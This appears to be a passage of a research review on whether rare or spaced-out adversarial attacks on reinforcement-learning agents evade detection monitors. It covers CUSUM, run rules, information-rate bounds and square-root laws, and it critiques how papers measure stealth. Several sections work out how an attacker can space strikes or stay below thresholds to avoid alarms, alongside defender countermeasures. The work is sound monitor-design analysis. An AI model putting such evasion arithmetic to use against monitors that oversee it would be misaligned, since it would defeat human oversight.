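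Other operators change the monitor. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of revisions to a public collection of detection rules. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in particular circumstances. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. An exclusion may be sensible, but it can also hide a real attack that fits the same description. Someone monitoring a game-playing agent or a robot could similarly exempt certain kinds of frame or raise the threshold. In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold barely reduced the chance of detecting the 250-step attack but eliminated nearly all of the chance of detecting the two-step one.

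### If the monitor almost never errs

Attacking rarely helps the attacker very little if d is close to 1 and a is close to 0. Suppose d is 0.99 and a is 0.00001. The monitor then flags the first attacked step 99% of the time, and only about 1% of clean games contain a false flag. An attacker who attacks two steps avoids every flag in one game out of 10,000. Attacking 250 steps would be even riskier, but no sensible attacker who wants to stay hidden would accept either risk.

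Some detectors reach very high values of d. The strongest one tested by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measures how sharply the output of the agent's network curves around a frame. In Pong, it caught every frame altered by three relatively simple attacks and 74% to 89% of the frames from three others, again while flagging 1% of clean frames. It still caught 71% when an attacker tried to evade it. The detectors in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) missed 0% to 4% of attacked observations in the reported cases, but some of these cases also had many false positives.

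Even with a high d, the base-rate problem remains unless a is much smaller than the fraction of steps attacked. With d = 1 and a = 0.01, the monitor flags both steps of the two-step attack but also about ten genuine steps, so only 17% of its flags are right. At a = 0.00001, nearly all the flags in an attacked game are right, even if d is only 0.30. But with d that low, the monitor misses the whole attack about half the time, so it needs both a high d and a very low a.

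False flags matter less if no person has to investigate them. The denoising defense just mentioned cleans up a flagged observation before the agent uses it, and Lin, Liu and colleagues' agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the suspicious one. A false flag then reduces the agent's performance only as much as acting on a reconstructed frame does, which may be very little. A designer can therefore accept a higher a in exchange for a higher d.

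### When the alarm comes too late

An attacker who needs only one step has to evade the monitor only once. If the monitor flags an attacked step with probability d = 0.30, it misses the attack 70% of the time, and the operator may never learn why the car crashed.

Correctly flagging an attacked step helps only if a person or system responds in time. The attacks on cars and robots in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* lasted one to five steps, so they were over before a person could have read an alarm. An automatic response could be fast enough, but it would have to act on a single flag, which could be false.

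*A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a late alarm in a computer model of a physical plant, though the attack is sustained rather than rare. If the attack lasts at least ten time slots, the plant has about a 55% chance of being in an unsafe state at slot 14. The monitor is very likely to raise no alarm until the attack ends. The alarm for a 100-slot attack would therefore come at slot 101 at the earliest, long after the plant may have become unsafe.

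Delay matters less when the attacker has to keep striking. At d = 0.30, the monitor produces its first true flag after an average of 3.3 attacked steps. In the 250-step attack, more than 240 attacked steps then remain, so an operator can wait for a dozen more flags before stopping the game and still prevent most of the harm. After a two-step attack on one point, stopping the game prevents further harm only if the attacker would strike again on the next point.

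## How much does rarity help against a monitor that adds up evidence?

A monitor that judges each step separately ignores a residual just under its threshold, even if the next fifty are also just under it. A monitor can instead score each residual by how strongly it suggests an attack, and add up the scores.

The best score is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the residual is under attack than without one. Suppose that clean residuals follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an attack moves the mean to 0.5. This attack is weak enough that a stateless monitor that flags 1% of clean steps would flag only 3.4% of attacked ones. The log-likelihood ratio for a residual x is 0.5x − 0.125 nats. It averages −0.125 on clean data and +0.125 under attack, so the running total tends to fall before the attack and rise after it starts.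 *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* calls this a fundamental property of the log-likelihood ratio. The average under attack is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

### The shortest possible delay

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The data change at an unknown moment, and the monitor should raise an alarm soon afterward but rarely before. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Gary Lorden's work, no procedure gives the shortest average delay for every possible starting moment. In 1971 Lorden therefore proposed comparing monitors by their worst-case average delay, among those whose mean time between false alarms is at least T. For large T, the best achievable delay is about

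ln(T) / I

where I is the information rate, the average evidence per time step that the attack gives a monitor that knows both the normal behavior and the attack's statistics. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to language models, gives a simple explanation. To keep false alarms T steps apart, the monitor has to collect ln(T) nats before it stops, and it collects I nats per step.

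With T = 10,000, the monitor needs 9.2 nats of evidence. At 0.125 nats per step, that takes about 74 steps. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats, or 18 steps, which is a much better trade-off than raising the threshold of a stateless monitor.

### Stealth as a low information rate

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, used this result to define stealth. They studied an attacker who alters the agent's actions, where the agent sees the resulting state but not the altered action. An attack is ε-stealthy if its information rate is at most ε. The rate is the KL divergence between the distributions of the next state with and without the attack, averaged over the situations that the attacked system visits. An ε-stealthy attack therefore takes at least about ln(T)/ε steps to detect.

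Most earlier work limited the size of the perturbation instead. Russo and Proutiere object that this does not guarantee stealth, because detectability also depends on the monitor's method and on how the system normally behaves. Suppose an altered action moves a machine by 0.1 units. If random disturbances normally move it by about 1 unit, the attack gives the monitor 0.005 nats of evidence per step. The same attack gives 50 nats per step, enough to expose it in a single step, if the disturbances are only about 0.01 units.

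Russo and Proutiere tested the idea on a simulated warehouse that holds up to 35 items and faces random demand averaging six items per round. The agent decides how many items to order, and the attacker changes the order. The researchers tuned several attacks to do similar harm. One could change an order by only a limited amount, while another chose its changes at random, with its estimated information rate capped at 0.21. The random attack took roughly three times as long to detect. They also proved that, for systems with linear dynamics and random noise, the best attack drawn from a bell curve balances harm and detectability better than the best deterministic one.

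These experiments support randomizing the attacker's actions, but they did not vary how often the attacker acts. To make the calculation manageable, Russo and Proutiere replaced the information rate with an upper bound. For an attacker who attacks a random fraction ν of steps, this bound is proportional to ν, as if the monitor knew which steps to examine, but the true rate can be much lower.

### When the timing is secret

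Suppose that the attacker makes a fresh random choice at every step and strikes with probability ν. The monitor knows ν and what attacked residuals look like, but not which steps the attacker chose. If q₀ is the distribution of clean residuals and q₁ that of attacked ones, every residual the monitor sees comes from the mixture

m(x) = (1 − ν) q₀(x) + ν q₁(x)

Let u(x) = q₁(x)/q₀(x) − 1, which is positive for residuals that the attack makes more common and negative for those it makes rarer. Then m(x) = q₀(x)(1 + νu(x)), and the information rate is

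I = average of (1 + νu) ln(1 + νu) over clean residuals

When νu is small, the expression being averaged is close to νu + ν²u²/2. The average of u over clean residuals is exactly zero, because both distributions have a total probability of one. The term proportional to ν therefore disappears, leaving

I ≈ ½ν²χ²

where χ², the chi-square distance between the two distributions, is the average of u² over clean residuals. Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, proved upper and lower bounds that confirm this approximation for small ν.

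Halving the attack fraction thus divides the evidence per step by four. One factor of two comes from having half as many attacked steps. The other comes from the monitor having to give each suspicious residual less weight, because it is now more likely to be an ordinary fluctuation.

In the example, χ² is e^0.25 − 1, or 0.284. At ν = 0.1, the approximation gives I = 0.00142, and the exact value is about 0.00138. With the exact value, the delay ln(T)/I is about 6,700 steps, about 670 of them attacked. The uniform attack's delay was 74 steps, so attacking a tenth as often multiplies the delay by about 90 and the number of attacked steps before the alarm by about nine.

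Suppose the attacker attacks every tenth step and the monitor has the schedule. Each attacked step supplies the full 0.125 nats and the other nine supply nothing, so I is 0.0125. The delay is about 740 steps, of which 74 are attacked, the same number as in the uniform attack. By this formula, attacking rarely delays detection but doesn't by itself increase the number of attacked steps before detection. The additional attacked steps come from the monitor's uncertainty about timing.

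An identity in Bloch's paper gives this loss exactly. The information rate with secret timing equals the rate with known timing minus the information that the residuals carry about which steps the attacker chose. In the example, the rate with secret timing is 0.0125 minus 0.0111, so the monitor loses 89% of its evidence by not knowing the timing.

Keeping the timing secret helps the attacker less when attacked steps are easy to recognize. Suppose the attack moves the mean residual by 3 instead of 0.5. With ν = 0.1, evidence accumulates at 0.45 nats per step if the monitor knows the schedule and about 0.21 if it does not. (The ν² approximation fails here because νu is no longer small.) With secret timing, detection takes about 43 steps. About four of those are attacked, only twice as many as the two under the uniform attack.

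### Very weak attacks

The formula ln(T)/I approximates the detection delay as T grows and the attack stays the same. It is only a rough guide when the predicted delay is close to T, as with a delay of 6,700 steps and T = 10,000. At ν = 0.01 it predicts a delay of 650,000 steps, which cannot be right because the monitor raises a false alarm every 10,000 steps on average.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, worked out what happens when an attacker knows T and makes the attack weaker as T increases. The monitor in their analysis is CUSUM, which has the best possible worst-case delay when it knows the attack's statistics. They found its alarm threshold h and its delay from two equations:

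e^h − h − 1 = T × I₀

delay = (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / I

I₀ is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is the average evidence against an attack from each step of clean data. For weak attacks, it nearly equals I. These equations were already known as approximations, and Ramtin and colleagues proved that they become exact as the attack's strength approaches zero.

The table applies both methods to the example. For the known schedule, the finer calculation uses only the residual from every tenth step, so one false alarm every 10,000 steps means one per 1,000 residuals examined.

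| Attack | Information rate I | Delay by ln(T)/I | Attacked steps | Finer estimate of delay | Attacked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.125 | 74 | 74 | 49 | 49 |
| Every tenth step, schedule known | 0.0125 | 740 | 74 | 310 | 31 |
| Random, ν = 0.1 | 0.00138 | 6,700 | 670 | 1,400 | 140 |
| Random, ν = 0.01 | 0.000014 | 650,000 | 6,500 | 7,200 | 72 |

The simple formula greatly exaggerates the benefit of attacking rarely. With random timing at ν = 0.1, it predicts 670 attacked steps before the alarm, but the attacker gets about 140, which is still almost three times as many as in the uniform attack. The prediction is too high because a monitor designed to detect a weak attack gives each residual a very small score. Its total rarely climbs far on clean data, so it can use a threshold of 2.9 nats instead of 9.2 without raising more false alarms. A predictable schedule is worse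 for the attacker than attacking every step, because the monitor can ignore nine-tenths of the steps and avoid the false alarms they would cause.

The last row shows that attacking less often can reduce the number of attacked steps. Reducing ν from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the delay five times as long but roughly halves that number. In this example, the number of attacked steps peaks at roughly 145, when the attacker strikes 6% or 7% of steps. At lower attack fractions, the delay approaches T, and most alarms would have happened without an attack.

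Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the detection delay grows in proportion to T, which happens if T × I₀ stays bounded. They also found that if the damage per step is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, the largest possible total damage before detection grows like √T. For random attacks, that square root is proportional to ν, so the total damage is proportional to the number of attacked steps. Making false alarms 100 times rarer would therefore increase the largest possible number of attacks before the alarm about tenfold.

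A game of Pong may end before any of this matters. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) considers a monitor that must limit its chance of raising a false alarm over a fixed number of steps. For n steps, a false alarm probability δ_F and a probability δ_D of detecting the change too late, the delay allowance must be at least about

[ln(n) + ln(1/δ_F) + ln(1 − δ_F − δ_D)] / K

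K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio under attack. For a random attack, K is ln(1 + ν²χ²), so evidence again falls with the square of ν. In a 1,000-step game with both probabilities set to 5%, the bound is about 39 steps for the uniform attack and 3,500 for the random attack at ν = 0.1. The bound is exact only for very long horizons, but 3,500 steps is more than three times the length of the game.

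### Data that could not occur normally

All these calculations require that any residual the attack can produce could also occur, however rarely, in normal operation. Otherwise, q₁/q₀ is infinite for some residuals, and so is the information rate. Observing even one of those residuals proves that an attack has taken place.

For example, a raw 8-bit image from the game cannot contain a pixel value between two brightness levels, so a monitor that checks for such values would catch the attack at the first altered frame. Attacking less often would delay detection only by delaying the first attack. If the attacker strikes at random with probability ν = 0.1 at each step, detection would take ten steps on average, however small the change in brightness.

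Russo and Proutiere impose this condition on their attacker, and in the warehouse experiment they had to restrict the size-limited attack to keep its information rate finite. They note that random disturbances in the system make the condition easy to satisfy. It fails more easily in predictable systems. For instance, if the monitor knows exactly what reward an action should bring, a different reward immediately reveals that the action was altered.

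The condition applies to what the monitor can check. If a false frame looks realistic but contradicts the previous one, as in Sun and colleagues' example of an erased pedestrian, only a monitor that compares frames can provide this kind of proof.

### How many attacked steps can stay hidden?

In the example, each strike adds 0.5 on average to the sum of the residuals, so an attacker who strikes k of an episode's n steps adds an average of 0.5k. The sum of n clean residuals has a standard deviation of √n, so the attack begins to stand out when k is a few times √n and is hard to see when k is much smaller.

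Attacking 100 random steps in a 1,000-step game adds 50 to the sum of the residuals, which normally varies by about 32. A monitor that adds up all the residuals and has a false alarm in 5% of clean games detects this attack about 47% of the time. If it adds up only the 100 attacked steps, it detects nearly every attack, because leaving out the noise from the other 900 steps reduces the normal variation to 10.

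To show that no cleverer monitor can escape this limit, one can multiply the information rate by the number of steps. Since ν is k/n, the total evidence is

n × ½ν²χ² = k²χ² / 2n

It stays below a fixed amount as long as k grows no faster than √n. A result called Pinsker's inequality then limits every possible monitor:

false alarm probability + miss probability ≥ 1 − √(total evidence / 2)

A monitor that ignores the data and guesses has a sum of exactly 1. To keep the sum above 0.9, the attacker in the example can strike about 0.375√n steps out of n, which is 12 out of 1,000, 38 out of 10,000 or 375 out of a million. The share of steps that an attacker can safely strike shrinks as the record grows, so an attacker who strikes any fixed fraction of steps eventually becomes detectable.

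The critical point attack can win a point of Pong within this limit, but not a whole game, which requires attacking 42 steps. If those steps fell at random, the monitor that adds up all the residuals would catch the attack in about 16% of games, again with false alarms in 5% of clean games.

But the steps at which an attack does most harm follow a pattern. Suppose that the ball is close to the agent's paddle at 100 of the 1,000 steps, and that the attacker chooses only from those steps. A monitor that adds up only the residuals from those 100 steps would catch the 42-step attack about 68% of the time. The attacker therefore has to balance harm against unpredictability, but the timing methods that produced the most efficient attacks are based only on harm.

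### Rare and weak signals

Statisticians studied nearly the same mixture before anyone attacked game-playing agents with it. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, considered n measurements, of which a small fraction may have a raised mean. They built on earlier results by Ingster, who had found exactly how large the shift must be for detection to be possible. If the affected fraction is n^(−β) and the shift is √(2r ln n) standard deviations, then for large n the best test succeeds almost always if r is above the following boundary and fails if it is below:

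- r = β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

The value β = ½ corresponds to √n affected measurements, the same square root as before. If fewer measurements are affected, a shift of fixed size eventually becomes undetectable as n grows. In a record of 10,000 steps, the smallest detectable shift is about 1.5 standard deviations for 32 attacked steps, 2.1 for ten and 2.8 for three. These figures are approximate because the theory describes very long records.

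When β is at least ¾, which here means ten attacked steps or fewer, a test that uses only the largest residual has the same detection boundary as the best possible test. Adding up evidence therefore helps a lot against attacks on hundreds of steps but little against attacks on two or three. The monitor can catch those short attacks only if individual attacked residuals stand out.

The best test in Ingster's analysis requires the affected fraction and the size of the shift. Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism detects everything above the same boundary without either. The method counts how many measurements exceed a threshold, subtracts the number expected by chance and divides by that count's standard deviation under chance alone. It does this for many thresholds and takes the largest result. For a single threshold, this means comparing the number of flags in a game of Pong with the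 usual ten. For weaker shifts (r below ¼), the best threshold is twice the size of the shift, because clean measurements exceed it so rarely that even a few extra measurements above it stand out.

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes work by Cai and colleagues, who found that the boundary can change dramatically when the affected measurements have a different spread as well as a shift.

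### Hidden radio messages

Donoho and Jin mention covert communication as an application, where a sender slightly increases the power on a few radio frequencies and often changes which ones. Covert communication also has a square-root law. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves it for a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob through random noise while a warden, Willie, listens. Alice can reliably send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while keeping Willie's test little better than guessing. If she tries to send more, either Willie detects her or Bob cannot read the message. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality and the fact that, for a weak signal, the KL divergence grows with the square of the signal's power.

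*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme in which Alice flips a biased coin for each use of the channel and transmits only on heads, which has a probability of about 1/√n. This is the random attack with ν near the square-root boundary. Bob knows the results of the flips and ignores the uses when Alice is silent, while Willie has to monitor every use. An attacker has an easier task than Alice in one respect, because the agent can act on false observations without knowing which ones are false, so the two don't need to share a secret.

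*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the limit on what Alice can hide is still on the order of √n bits when Willie knows the protocol, the timing and the state of the channel, but not the message or any secret key. It also proves that, in its model, concentrating the signal in a few moments does not increase the leading term of this limit, so a faint continuous signal is at least as good.

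The same is true in the residual example. An attack that shifts the mean by 0.5 at a random tenth of steps has an average shift of 0.05 and supplies 0.00138 nats of evidence per step. An attack that shifts the mean by 0.05 at every step supplies 0.00125, so it would be slightly harder for this monitor to detect. Rare attacks have the advantage only if small perturbations do disproportionately little harm. This is plausible for an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, because a perturbation too small to change its choice has no effect.

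## Why might an attacker avoid continuous runs?

The attack described earlier strikes 100 random steps of a 1,000-step game of Pong and shifts the mean residual at those steps by 0.5 standard deviations. A monitor that adds up all the residuals detects it about 47% of the time. If the 100 attacked steps instead form a single run, a monitor can add up every stretch of 100 consecutive residuals and look at the largest total. With the same false alarm rate, this monitor detects the attack more than 95% of the time.

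This monitor can work without the run's starting point, because a run of 100 steps can start at only 901 places in the game. If the 100 steps are scattered, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ possible arrangements, too many to test one by one. Knowing that the attacked steps are consecutive is therefore nearly as useful as knowing which steps they are. Most practical monitors with a memory look for abnormal steps that are close together, so an attacker can make these monitors less effective by spreading out the same number of attacked steps.

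### Run rules and moving windows

A run rule raises an alarm only after several abnormal steps in a row. For example, one of the monitors that Sun and colleagues used requires three. Chance rarely produces three false flags in a row, so the operator can flag individual steps much more freely without causing many false alarms.

The residuals of the earlier monitor follow a bell curve that an attack shifts by 1.8 standard deviations. If the monitor flags 5% of clean steps, it flags 56% of attacked ones. With a rule that raises an alarm after three flags in a row, false alarms occur about once every 8,400 steps, and a continuous attack triggers an alarm after 11 steps on average. A monitor that judges each step separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 33 steps.

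The run rule does much worse if the attacker strikes every other step, because three flags in a row must then include at least one clean step, which the monitor flags only 5% of the time. The average delay rises to about 127 steps, of which 64 are attacked. The simpler monitor would detect this attack in about 65 steps.

A moving window adds up the residuals from the last few steps. The order of steps within the window doesn't matter, so the attacker has to space attacks far enough apart that no window contains too many. Suppose attacked residuals are 2.5, clean ones are 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total over four steps exceeds 6. Three attacked steps in a row bring the total to 7.5, but attacking every other step never brings it above 5.

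The best window length depends on how long the attack lasts, because a shorter window leaves out some of the evidence and a longer one adds noise from clean steps. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) derives the moving average, CUSUM and a window-limited CUSUM from the same likelihood calculation, under different assumptions about what the designer knows of the change's duration.

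### CUSUM step by step

CUSUM has no fixed window. It keeps a running sum that starts at zero, and at each step it calculates

new sum = max(0, old sum + residual − drift)

In *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, the monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, then resets the sum to zero. The residuals measure a distance and are never negative, so without the drift the sum would keep growing in normal operation.

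The floor at zero stops a long clean period from hiding a later attack. With a drift of 1.5 and no floor, 400 clean steps with residuals of zero would lower the sum to −600. An attack that raises the sum by 1 per step would then need more than 600 steps to trigger an alarm.

The table uses a threshold of 3 and the same residuals as before, 2.5 for attacked steps and 0 for clean ones. With a drift of 1.5, each attacked step adds 1 to the sum, and each clean step subtracts 1.5, though the sum never falls below zero.

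| Sum after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step attacked, drift 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (alarm) | |
| Every other step attacked, drift 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every other step attacked, drift 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 (alarm) | | |

The continuous attack triggers an alarm at the fourth step because the sum must exceed the threshold of 3, not just equal it. The alternating attack never triggers one, even if it continues for the whole game and hits 500 steps.

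Some of the attacked steps can be consecutive. Three attacked steps followed by two clean ones produce sums of 1, 2, 3, 1.5 and 0, so the attacker could repeat this pattern indefinitely and attack 60% of steps. Attacking a higher share would eventually trigger an alarm, because the average residual would exceed the drift.

According to *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025), CUSUM is more sensitive than single-step tests to subtle, persistent deviations. The alternating attack avoids detection because its deviations don't persist.

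### Noise makes spacing less reliable

The example favors the attacker because clean residuals are exactly zero. Suppose instead that each clean residual is the absolute value of a number drawn from a standard bell curve, which averages about 0.8. With a drift of 1.5, a clean step then lowers the sum by only about 0.7 on average, while an attacked step adds 1. Under the alternating attack, the sum therefore rises gradually until the monitor raises an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have to attack fewer than about 41% of steps.

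Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, derived a general version of this limit. They considered attackers who falsify or jam the meter readings of a power grid, and a CUSUM monitor that adds up log-likelihood ratios. While the attack is on, the sum rises by an average of KL(f₁, f₀) per step, where f₁ and f₀ are the distributions of the data with and without the attack. While it is off, the sum falls by an average of KL(f₀, f₁) until it reaches zero. For the average sum to stay low, the attack fraction must satisfy

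ν < KL(f₀, f₁) / [KL(f₁, f₀) + KL(f₀, f₁)]

If an attack shifts a bell curve without changing its width, the two divergences are equal and the limit is one half. The monitor's threshold doesn't affect this limit, but a higher threshold allows longer runs. Kurt and colleagues therefore warn that on-and-off attacks are especially effective against operators who must set a high threshold because they tolerate very few false alarms.

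An attack that meets these conditions can still be detected, because the data are random and the attacker controls the sum only on average. In the 0.5-standard-deviation attack, each attacked step adds 0.125 nats on average, and a CUSUM monitor with 10,000 steps between false alarms has a threshold of about 7.1 nats. The conditions would therefore allow runs of up to 57 steps. But this monitor detects a continuous attack after an average of 49 steps, so a 57-step run would probably trigger an alarm, and the attacker would need to stop much sooner to avoid one.

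### How a defender can respond

Spacing out attacks does not hide a perturbation that is large enough to detect on its own. In the CUSUM example, a single residual of 5 raises the sum to 3.5 and triggers an alarm immediately, however long the attacker waits between attacks. The same residual alone does not trigger a rule that requires three abnormal steps in a row. An attacker who makes larger changes to attack less often could therefore evade the run rule but not CUSUM.

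The defender can also lower the drift. With a drift of 0.5, an attacked step adds 2 and a clean step subtracts only 0.5, so CUSUM detects the alternating attack at its second attacked step. But a lower drift causes more false alarms. If clean residuals average 0.8, as in the noisy example, the sum rises by 0.3 per step without any attack, and the monitor raises a false alarm roughly every ten steps. With a drift of 1.5, false alarms are at least 1,500 steps apart on average.

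A run rule can allow for gaps by requiring three abnormal steps in any ten instead of three in a row. If the monitor flags every attacked step, the alternating attack then triggers an alarm at step 5. An attacker can still avoid the alarm by attacking every fifth step, because any ten consecutive steps then include only two attacked steps. This rule therefore limits how often an attacker can attack undetected, as well as how long each run can be.

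This rule also raises more false alarms, but not enough to make it impractical. If the monitor flags 1% of clean steps, three false flags in a row occur about once in a million steps, and three in any ten about once in 30,000. Factories have used similar rules since the 1950s, such as raising an alarm when two out of three measurements are more than two standard deviations from normal on the same side. A standard set of four rules raises a false alarm about once every 92 measurements, compared with once every 370 for its single-measurement rule alone.

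A defender could also exploit regular spacing by running one CUSUM on the odd-numbered steps and another on the even-numbered ones. The alternating attack would then hit every step that one of them monitors, triggering an alarm at the fourth attacked step, which is step 7 of the game.

Kurt and colleagues simulated a power grid with 23 meters and an attacker who strikes for one step and then waits for three. They added two tests to their CUSUM monitor, one that checks a single step and one that compares a sliding window of data with normal operation. The extra tests made almost no difference when the operator accepted frequent false alarms, but when false alarms had to be rare, they greatly reduced the share of attacks that weren't detected within 50 steps. Kurt and colleagues did not compare this attack with a continuous one of the same kind and strength, so the experiment doesn't measure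 how much the spacing helped the attacker.

### Few steps and separate steps

Attacking only a few steps is different from spacing the attacks apart. The alternating attack never hits two steps in a row, but it hits half the steps in the game. The critical point attack needs only two steps to win a point of Pong, but those steps are consecutive. They would bring the sum in the CUSUM example to only 2, and two steps alone cannot trigger a three-in-a-row rule, so this attacker can avoid both alarms without any spacing.

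The two demands can also conflict, because the moments when an attack does the most harm tend to cluster. On one drive in the TORCS racing simulator, *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that the critical point attack tended to select steps 105 to 135, when the car was near a corner. In Pong, an unattacked frame between the two attacked ones might give the agent time to correct its mistake.

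Spacing out the attacks made little difference to the harm they caused in the ARB4WM benchmark, but these attacks did not target critical moments, so there were no clusters for spacing to break up.

In *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) reported the lengths of attack runs in an early experiment with a limited attack budget. They trained an attacker to jam a radio user who chooses one of 16 channels in each time slot. Only two channels are good at any time. Without jamming, the user picked a good channel more than 85% of the time.

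The attacker could jam one channel per slot and did so only when its network was confident enough in its choice of channel. It also had to stop once it had used its budget for each period of 1,000 slots. With a budget of 30% of slots, it reduced the user's accuracy to 34.6%, and a larger budget lowered accuracy only slightly further. All runs of jamming were shorter than ten slots, and the most common length was one slot.

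These short runs are not evidence that the attacker was trying to hide. Wang and colleagues set the budget to save power, and they did not test a monitor against different run lengths. Chance would also produce short runs. If an attacker jams each slot independently with probability 0.3, 70% of runs last one slot, and only about one in 50,000 lasts ten or more.

### Evidence that outlasts the attack

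So far, we have assumed that each attacked step produces one abnormal residual. In practice, a single perturbation can produce several, so residuals may stay abnormal between attacked steps.

The Atari agents in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* receive the last four images at every step. If an attacker alters one image as it leaves the game, it stays in the agent's input for four steps. Suppose a monitor checks the whole input and computes a residual of 2.5 at each of those steps. The CUSUM sum then rises from 1 to 4 and triggers an alarm after a single altered image. If the residuals are only 2, the sum reaches 2 and takes two more steps to return to zero. The attacker would have to leave at least five clean images between altered ones for the sum to return to zero each time.

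The attacker might instead alter the four-image input at one step and leave the next input untouched. But consecutive inputs share three images, and a monitor could check whether those images match.

Monitors that compare neighboring frames have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues' CUSUM test bases its residual on the distance between consecutive observed frames, so an altered frame between two genuine ones can produce two abnormal distances, one when it appears and one when it disappears. If the attacker alters every other frame, every distance may be abnormal. With residuals of 2.5, the CUSUM example would raise an alarm at the fourth step, after only two altered frames.

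The monitor's estimate can also take time to recover after false readings stop. Kurt and colleagues' monitor tracks the power grid with two estimates, one calculated as if there were no attack and one corrected for a possible attack. False readings pull the first estimate away from the truth. When genuine readings return, the corrected estimate may still fit them better. The monitor counts this as evidence of an attack, so the CUSUM statistic can keep rising for a while. An attacker who stops when the statistic is just below the threshold could therefore trigger the alarm during the pause.

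## Has the claim been tested against monitors at different attack frequencies?

The calculations so far predict that rare or spaced-out attacks are harder for some monitors to detect. To test this, a researcher has to run a monitor, vary only the attack frequency, and compare the results. Many papers state that rarity hides an attack, and others measure stealth by the number of attacked steps, but neither kind tests the claim. The papers discussed here that ran a monitor either tried a single attack frequency or changed several things at once.

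### Following the citations

Lin, Hong and colleagues first argued in 2017 that limiting an attack to a small subset of steps helps keep the agent from detecting it. Three years later, *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* made the stronger claim that if an attacker alters too many steps, the false inputs "can be easily detected and corrected by the agent". The paper cites no evidence for this, and its experiments measured only the agent's reward and the number of attacked steps.

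Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then cited that 2020 paper as grounds for concluding that an anomaly detector will have difficulty detecting an attack with few enough attacked steps. But the cited experiments did not include an anomaly detector. They showed that attacking one or two well-chosen steps is enough to crash a simulated car or win a point of Pong. This supports the premise that a few attacked steps can do enough harm, but not the premise that a monitor will miss them. The 2020 paper had offered the second premise as a reason for designing an attack, and the 2022 paper treated it as a finding about detectors.

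The assumption is still plausible, as the earlier calculations show, but these citations do not test it.

### Attack counts as a measure of stealth

Deep-Attack, the method in the 2022 paper, trains an attacker that decides at each step whether to strike. Part of its reward is meant to encourage stealth:

short-term reward = success rate − attack rate

The success rate is the share of attacked steps at which the agent changes its action, and the attack rate is the attack fraction ν. A second, long-term reward measures how far the agent's score has fallen, on a scale from 0 for the best possible score to 1 for the worst. The attacker's total reward is the average of the two. Li and colleagues illustrate it with three attacks on a Pong agent:

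| Agent's score | Success rate | Attack fraction (ν) | Short-term reward | Long-term reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9.38 | 100% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| −8.69 | 100% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| −11.44 | 98% | 4% | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The first two attacks do almost the same damage, but the second needs about a quarter as many attacked steps and gets a much higher total. This scoring makes sense for measuring efficiency, but it has several problems as a measure of stealth.

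An attack's success rate has little to do with how well it hides. Suppose one attacker attacks 10% of steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while another attacks 1% of steps and succeeds half the time. The short-term reward is 0.80 for the first and 0.49 for the second, although the second alters a tenth as many frames. If anything, a perturbation that changes the agent's action is easier for a monitor to notice, because the agent then behaves oddly as well.

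The formula also leaves out the size of the perturbation. Li and colleagues computed perturbations with three standard methods, including C&W and PGD, and found that C&W left the cleanest images. In Pong, Deep-Attack's total was 0.15 with C&W and 0.98 with PGD. The C&W total was presumably lower mainly because its perturbations did less harm, but the formula doesn't include how much harder they were to see. An attacker could raise its total by making larger changes, as long as they switched the agent's action more reliably.

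Finally, the attack rate doesn't depend on how the attacked steps are arranged. A single run of 100 steps and 100 separate steps have the same rate, but a monitor that looks for consecutive abnormal steps would treat them very differently.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ATS-O2A*, proposed nearly the same measure for a different attack:

F = 0.5 × (success rate − attack frequency + reward change)

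Reward change is the fall in the agent's reward divided by the largest possible fall. In Pong, when the attacks used PGD perturbations against an agent trained with DQN, F was 0.951 for the paper's attack, 0.886 for Lin and colleagues' timing rule and 0.653 for a comparison attack called "uniform". In Ms. Pac-Man, against another kind of agent, the uniform attack scored higher than the paper's attack.

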